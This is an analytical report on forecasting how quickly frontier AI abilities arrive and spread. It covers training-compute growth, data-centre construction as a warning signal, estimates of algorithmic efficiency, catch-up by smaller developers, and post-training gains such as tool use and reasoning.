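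A lab can sharply increase the compute it uses for a training run without waiting for a new data centre. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have been spending heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long pretraining run. Such a developer may already have several times as much compute in operation as its last big run used. It can also rent more compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

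### The case for a slowdown

Longer runs have supplied a third of past growth, and they can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date gains training time by starting earlier, but has to start with older chips and older methods. Suppose that waiting improves what a month of training buys at a continuous rate r. A run of length T that must end on a fixed date is then worth

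$$V(T) \propto T e^{-rT}$$

which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 1.35-fold gain in hardware price-performance. This gives r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit. At sixfold a year it would be under six months.

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else compensated, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several clusters, but either approach would require more chips.

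Growth in chip supply has also slowed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. The leading labs' compute has grown faster than the supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025.

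AI labs can't indefinitely increase their compute faster than the world's total grows. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the total. For the total itself to grow fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

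| What grows | Growth per year | Months to grow fourfold | Months to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute since 2020 | 5× | 10.3 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 12.0 | 19.9 |
| Training compute if runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 18.2 | 30.2 |

If growth in training compute slowed to the growth rate of chip sales, a forecast that looks ahead over a fourfold increase in compute would give eight months more warning than at the fivefold rate. That is a large gain, but planners might rely on it before growth has slowed.

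A third argument concerns lead times. In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long a compute project takes, from planning a new model to deploying it, at different levels of investment. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new cutting-edge chip factory, needed once investment reaches about $300 billion, takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year.

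Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next, so longer projects mean a longer wait between decisions. Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI's compute spending trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. If the same extra year applied to training runs, a tenfold increase in compute that now takes 17 months would take 29.

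Their argument is about a lab's whole stock of compute, and they do not claim that it applies to training runs straight away. They expected labs to be able to keep growing training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving those runs a larger share of the stock. They also point out that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, better benchmarks could let investors judge returns sooner, and a government could push a project through. They allow that the added lead time per tenfold step could be as little as four months.

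The evidence since then is mixed. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. An August 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth, but another listed there, from June, found that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

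However, Epoch AI found no site that would be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, the current largest, before the second half of 2027. The evidence as a whole still suggests that the slowdown had not reached the leading labs' total compute by late 2026, though it doesn't measure the size of their training runs.

### Data centres as an early signal

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and is too large to hide. This gives outsiders a way of anticipating compute growth that doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish. Epoch AI dates three milestones for each large American site:

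1. Construction starts when satellite images or permits first show land clearing or building work.
2. The site becomes operational when documents or images indicate a finished building with power and cooling. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is complete.
3. The site reaches one gigawatt when its estimated total power first passes that level.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports build times from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI gives 2.1 years for a gigawatt site. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute rises about 29-fold in that time, so construction can start well before a fourfold or tenfold forecast is due.

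Epoch AI's data include Meta's Hyperion site from December 2024, three years before the projected date, when it had no computing capacity. If Meta devoted the whole site to one six-month run at the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, the run would use about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to Nesov's guess for 2028. An official watching the site would know years ahead that such a run was possible, though not whether it would happen.

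The same data show jumps in advance. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had been growing 3.3-fold a year, but projected that it would stay at Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026 until October 2027. Two new sites would then raise it to 2.0 million and 3.5 million within about six weeks of each other. The November dashboard lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, which makes the jump smaller, but it still follows a long plateau.

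Construction is a weaker signal of how the buildings will be used. A site may run experiments, train models or serve users, and Epoch AI notes that the buildings at a site may or may not be networked together. The largest data centre may therefore not be the largest training cluster, and a developer could link several smaller sites for one training run. A building's owner may also not be its user, as the rental of Colossus 1 shows. Observers can't learn about better training methods by watching construction either.

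Epoch AI's site estimates also contain measurement errors. For record-setting sites, it expects its capacity estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 and its opening date within three months about 80% of the time. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. By September 2026 its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute. It concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, so it could miss a big project elsewhere. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 1.3 in capacity shifts a forecast by only about two months. Uncertainty about what share of a site will go to one training run affects the forecast far more.

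### The missing compute data

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts as of 12 August 2026. The audit covered 62 models, 35 with openly available weights and 27 closed. Every open model had an estimate of its training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed model from 2026. Costa had set out to forecast capability milestones but found the data inadequate. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete.

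Costa chose the sample by hand, so 19 in 27 is not the rate for all closed models. Developers know their own figures and can calculate their own growth rates from them. The problem affects governments and independent researchers, and it is worst for the models they most need to know about.

Whether a model has a compute figure depends on who made it, how they released it and when, so a trend fitted to the available figures will lean towards older models and open ones. Filling in the missing figures by assuming fivefold growth would only reproduce that assumption in the trend. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore mostly describes growth before then, and applying it to late 2026 is extrapolation.

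The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the model to 9 July 2025. If the frontier has grown fivefold a year since then, the largest run by early December 2026 would be about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov's guess for 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4, the largest run is still about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

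These three cases differ little in their long-run averages. From GPT-3 to December 2026, frontier training compute grows about 4.4-fold, 3.6-fold and 3.1-fold a year, even though growth since Grok 4 ranges from fivefold a year to none. But the cases lead to very different warnings. A forecast with a multiple of four and a reference model the size of Grok 4 puts the ability at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On the fivefold trend, the frontier passed that level in May 2026. On Nesov's estimate, it has not reached that level yet. If Grok 4 still holds the record, compute has to grow fourfold to get there.

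## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

A compute-multiple forecast assumes that developers keep using the reference model's methods, but they constantly improve those methods. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Better algorithms and training data lower the compute that an ability requires, so developers reach it sooner.

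### Two growth rates multiplied

Suppose frontier training compute grows by a factor g each year, while the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor a. After t years, frontier models use $C_0 g^t$ and the ability needs $N C_0 / a^t$. The ability arrives when these are equal:

$$(g a)^t = N \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln N}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A fourfold multiple then lasts 1.386 / 2.708 = 0.51 years, or about 6.1 months, compared with 10.3 months from compute growth alone. The warning period still runs from when the frontier is level with the reference model to when a developer finishes training the first model with the ability. By then, frontier compute has grown 2.3-fold, and more efficient algorithms have reduced the requirement from 4 times the reference model's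 compute to 2.3 times.

If training compute stopped growing, threefold yearly efficiency gains would still produce the ability in about 15 months.

Threefold is close to the best-known estimate, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, a fourfold multiple would last less than three months. But the estimates don't all measure the same thing, and the highest ones shouldn't be used in this formula.

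### Estimates from past models

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters P, the amount of training data D, and the loss on standard collections of text (WikiText and Penn Treebank). They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more valuable every year:

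$$L = \frac{A}{P_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}, \qquad P_{\text{eff}} = P e^{pY}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{qY}$$

Y is the number of years since a reference date. Because compute is roughly 6PD, effective compute grows by a factor of $e^{p+q}$ a year even if P and D stay the same. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every $\ln 2/(p+q)$ years.

The first version of the paper gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives about 8 months, with a much wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The first interval implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year, and the second implies a factor of 1.5 to 64. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold multiple lasts 4.8 to 7.6 months on the first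 interval and 2.9 to 8.4 months on the second.

The range is wide partly because developers adopted better methods while also increasing compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The fit also can't separate the effect of better training text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text. And it assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this may be a devastating objection.

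A newer approach uses benchmark scores instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. For their main estimate of efficiency, they modeled capability as $k \ln C + b$, where C is training compute and b reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models built in similar ways, then measured how fast b rose. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The intervals for different model families together ran from twofold to 50-fold.

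That range is wide because k is in an exponent. When b rises by $\Delta b$ a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$ a year. Halving k would square this factor even if $\Delta b$ stayed the same. But $\Delta b$ would also be larger, because compute would account for less of the observed progress and b for more. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

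### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual improvements saved, which averages over a decade don't show. They trained a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements they tested, including the move to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

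A saving of about eightfold is far below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues calculated by extending their trend from 2014 to 2023. (No comparison in their data shows even half that gain.) Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend holds up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain at that scale.

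A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the number of parameters, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. At 2023 compute levels, this correction reduced the compute needed by about 3.7-fold. All improvements since 2012 together reduced it 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

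Forecasters can mistake a scale-dependent improvement for continuing invention. If one design's advantage over another grows as $C^s$ and compute grows g-fold a year, the measured advantage grows by a factor of $g^s$ a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent Transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. Compared with standard Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, which comes from using only part of the network for each token.

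If the reference model is a Transformer, N already includes most of the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, because the scaling law fitted to that model's family reflects the Transformer's steep improvement with compute. Shortening the wait by an efficiency rate measured against LSTMs would count that advantage twice. The right value of a covers only improvements on the reference model's own methods, and it could be well below the historical average.

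The evidence for scale dependence relies on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also leave out training data and anything invented after 2023. Epoch AI accepts that scale dependence explains part of the measured progress but points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that improvement, but scale dependence can't.

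### Better data

Ho and colleagues' measure would miss much of the benefit of better data, because choosing more educational training text can make a model much better at answering questions while doing little to help it predict the Penn Treebank. The link between loss and ability also shifts when the data changes, as the two OpenLLaMA series showed. A forecaster interested in a particular ability should therefore prefer an efficiency rate measured on something close to that ability. According to Epoch AI, one comparison on the MMLU exam questions, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute, implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

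A benchmark-based rate may instead overstate progress on abilities that nobody trains for directly, because developers tune their models to well-known tests. Many dangerous abilities may be of this kind.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

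These runs used less than a millionth of the compute of a frontier model, and it is unclear which way that biases the result. Small models have limited capacity, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. But much research on model design made very large runs possible, which doesn't appear as a saving in a small run. Patel and Han also tested only freely available web text, not the synthetic data and expert-written material that the leading companies spend heavily on.

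The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a similar figure. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. Hans Gundlach estimates from the records, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data raises that to about 2.2-fold. Some of the winning techniques work only on small models, so part of this modest gain may not carry over to frontier models.

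### The double-counting dispute

Three often-quoted figures for algorithmic progress are similar. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated about threefold in *The Price of Progress*. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the agreement is a coincidence. He thinks the first figure mainly reflects scale dependence, the second counts some gains twice, and the third is right but describes something else.

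*The Price of Progress* covers inference, the use of a finished model, rather than training. It uses the market prices of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. It fits the logarithm of the price against the model's score and the date, and finds that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models offering the best value. To isolate the effect of algorithms, it keeps only open-weight models, whose profit margins are thin because many companies can host them, and divides out the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

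That rate measures how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper to use. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A commenter objected that distillation should be a one-time gain, since the small models then improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep prices falling, because as the large models improve, smaller and smaller models can reach any given score. The large model has to exist before developers can distill it, so a forecaster can't use this rate to predict when that model will arrive.

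The charge of double counting concerns Amodei's figure, which covers both better model designs and more efficient ways of running a model on its hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, but only 40% after it buys more chips. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. They might reasonably call that a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider sees a larger cluster at the same utilisation and records the whole increase as compute. Utilisation is one of the four factors in training compute, so a forecaster who multiplies the outsider's g by the engineers' a counts that gain twice.

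Byrnes also doubts that the gain is as large as fourfold a year. That rate compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which seems far too much for changes to the Transformer. Gains from software optimisation are also limited, because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes gains from longer context windows, better data and training methods such as reinforcement learning.

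Replies to the post changed some of these numbers. One commenter found that published utilisation figures for large training runs ranged only from 30% to 55% between 2019 and 2025, which supports Byrnes's view that optimisation mostly offsets the difficulty of running bigger clusters. But the same commenter listed 15 recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a new optimiser said to give about a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach answered that the techniques fell outside the period the study covered. Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms, previously three- to fivefold, to tenfold.

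Others defended the original figures. Amodei was describing the current rate, so compounding it over seven years may be unfair, though Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower when easy improvements were still available. One commenter noted that Ho and colleagues' data after 2018 include models of many sizes from different years. A good enough fit could in principle separate the effect of time from the effect of scale, but compute and date are so closely correlated that the result would be noisy.

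The speedrun records suggest that software optimisation accounts for little of the recent gain at small scale. Almost all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations, and other improvements gave only about a 1.1-fold speedup, although the competition started from software that was already well optimised.

Double counting changes a short forecast only a little. If a claimed fourfold annual gain from algorithms includes a 1.5-fold gain already counted in compute growth, correcting the error lengthens the warning for a capability that needs four times today's effective compute from 5.6 months to 6.4. The dispute over whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters more, because resolving it could remove most of the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

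### Which rate dates the first arrival

To predict when the first model with an ability will appear, a forecaster needs to know how fast training requirements fall for frontier developers, relative to the reference model's methods. Nobody can observe this rate directly, because that would require training a frontier-sized model with old methods to see how much compute the new ones save, and no company would pay for that. The available estimates are all substitutes with known flaws. The table shows how many months of warning several of them imply, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

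| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Methods held fixed | 10.3 | 17.2 | 34.3 |
| 1.3× | Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 8.9 | 14.8 | 29.5 |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small models | 8.1 | 13.4 | 26.8 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, measured against LSTMs | 7.1 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 6.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 4.3 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

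The gains in the table range from 1.3-fold to tenfold, but the warning from a fourfold multiple varies only by about a factor of two, because much of the progress in every row comes from compute growth. The tenfold figure is Ho's personal guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so adding a separate allowance for those gains would count them twice.

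A threefold rate is a reasonable working assumption for pretraining. Controlled experiments give lower estimates, but they used small models and left out the data that companies pay most for. Benchmark-based estimates are higher, but may include gains from tuning models to the tests. The tenfold row is also useful to planners for whom being late would be worse than being early.

Large gains are also rare, which a yearly rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinchilla correction was equal to 8 to 16 months of progress. Developers can't make either change again, and between such changes the true rate would be below the average.

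If a lab found another sevenfold improvement, an ability with a multiple of four would appear in the next model it trained that way, even if that model used no more compute than the reference model. The warning would shrink to the length of that training run, and people outside the lab might not know the run had begun. The lab itself might be surprised. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent improvements can look modest in small tests, so developers may not learn how good one is until they have done a large run.

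### Which rate dates the spread to smaller developers

Once a model first achieves an ability, other developers can reproduce it with less and less compute. This catch-up progress seems to be much faster than progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures it by fixing a score on an index of benchmarks and finding the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date. It then uses a line through those record-setting models to estimate how fast the requirement fell. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell nearly 60-fold a year by a weighted average over different score levels, and 16-fold a year by the median.

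Each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can dominate it. At one score level, the compute requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI describes a similar problem with Grok 4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall in one month is equivalent to more than 200-million-fold a year, but xAI had clearly used more compute than it needed. The fast rates don't depend entirely on such cases, though. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models that critics considered wasteful, the average rate fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar calculation, with a central estimate of about tenfold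 and a range from 2 to 400.

Unlike the first developer to reach an ability, followers know that it is achievable and may know roughly how. They can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's performance while using 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but it can't bring forward the first model to have that ability, because it requires a model that already has it.

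Scale dependence implies that small developers benefit least from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is compatible with such fast catch-up if followers gain mainly from data and distillation. The two findings also concern very different models, since even the lowest-compute models near the top of MIRI's index used tens of millions of times more than 10¹⁶ FLOP.

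Suppose a smaller developer can afford 1/R of the compute that the first model with the ability used, and its budget stays the same. If the requirement falls by a factor c each year, the developer must wait

$$t_{\text{spread}} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln c}$$

years after the first arrival. For a developer with a hundredth of the compute, that is about 20 months at 16-fold a year and 13 to 14 months at 60-fold. With a fourfold forecast and the 6.1 months from before, the frontier gets the ability after half a year, and the smaller developer gets it 20 to 26 months after the starting date.

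A planner who used the 60-fold rate for the frontier would expect the first arrival in 2.9 months instead of 6.1, because that rate includes gains that depend on a model nobody has built. Using the threefold rate for the spread would overstate how long the smaller developer needs to catch up, giving more than four years when it may need little more than one.

The catch-up rate therefore also determines how long a compute threshold keeps covering models with a dangerous ability. *The Closing Window* warns that regulators would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that training could eventually move to clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls 16-fold a year, developers could reproduce it below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 10 months. At 60-fold a year, this would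 take about 7 months.

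## Capability gains made after pretraining

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Yet on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times the pretraining compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). Because gains like o1's come from further work on an existing model, they can shorten a forecast's warning much faster than bigger training runs or better pretraining methods, which raise ability only when a developer pretrains a new model.

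### How a finished model improves

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to make a pretrained model more capable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tools such as a calculator or web browser help with things the model does badly by itself. Scaffolding is software that splits a job into steps, keeps notes and feeds error messages back to the model. A model can also use more computation on each answer, either by reasoning at length first or by producing many answers and picking the best. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to reason at length.

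Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. This matters for warning because, if the ability is already there, a tester who samples many answers can spot it before further training makes it reliable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles.

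Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened the models' existing preference for correct moves, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that the models had almost never made. Sampling the models repeatedly before this training would therefore have revealed much of the improvement, but not all.

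The same experiments contain good news for forecasts based on pretraining loss, since that loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved, R, rose with reinforcement-learning compute C roughly as

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B \log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the share solved at a fixed starting amount, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope B was steeper for models that had seen more pretraining text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text behaved in the same way. If this holds at the frontier, a better pretrained model gains more from each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a gain measured on an older model may understate what the next one will get.

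### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares different techniques by converting their benefits into training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
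2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model would score p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the gain, P.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published scores, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system.

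| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10× |
| Agent that tests and revises its own code (LATS) | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | 80× |
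| Automatic checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers (Minerva) | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey gave more than a fivefold gain, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Far more people can afford this fine-tuning than can afford to train a frontier model.

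The largest figures are the least trustworthy. A gain in the thousands may only mean that extra pretraining helps so little on that task that no realistic amount would match the technique. InstructGPT's figure comes from human ratings, which its developers trained it to improve. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for Minerva combined with a vote among many answers on a hard maths test, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that their formula was not valid in this case. They also expect diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the gains in the table would probably give far too high a total.

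These figures describe techniques from 2020 to 2023, many of which developers have since adopted as standard. If a forecaster's reference model uses tools and reasons step by step, the compute multiple already reflects those gains. P should include only improvements that the forecast left out.

### What reasoning models added

Epoch AI used the same idea in its 2025 estimate for reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. It repeated this on two maths benchmarks, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from nothing to about a hundredfold, with a central estimate of tenfold. The tenfold figure is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which models were built from which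 and had few data points for its curves.

For the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University attributes more of the gain to longer thinking. On Ord's reading of the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only a little better than its predecessor when both used the same number of tokens, and most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many.

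If Ord is right, P depends partly on how much a user is willing to pay. Ord cites two estimates that 1,000 times more compute per answer achieves about as much as 100 times more training compute. Assuming the same relationship holds for smaller increases, multiplying the compute per answer by I gives

$$P = I^{2/3}$$

A gain of four then requires only eight times more compute per answer. Someone who wanted an ability with a compute multiple of four could buy that extra compute without waiting for a developer to train a larger model. The cost recurs with every answer, which would limit large-scale use but not a single serious attempt. But Ord notes that scores on some tasks level off however long a model runs before answering.

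### From a gain to a date

Suppose frontier developers or users find a one-off gain P that the forecast didn't include. An ability that needed N times the reference model's compute now needs N/P times as much. If compute grows by a factor g a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the arrival time in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln (N/P)}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

With N = 4, P = 2, and yearly growth of fivefold in compute and threefold in efficiency, the time to arrival is 0.693 / 2.708 = 0.26 years, or about 3.1 months. Without the gain it would be 6.1 months. Both periods start when the frontier is level with the reference model and end when the first model has the ability. The table gives months to arrival for other cases, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year.

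| Compute multiple N | No gain | P = 2 | P = 5 | P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 | 3.1 | None | None |
| 10 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 3.1 | None |
| 100 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

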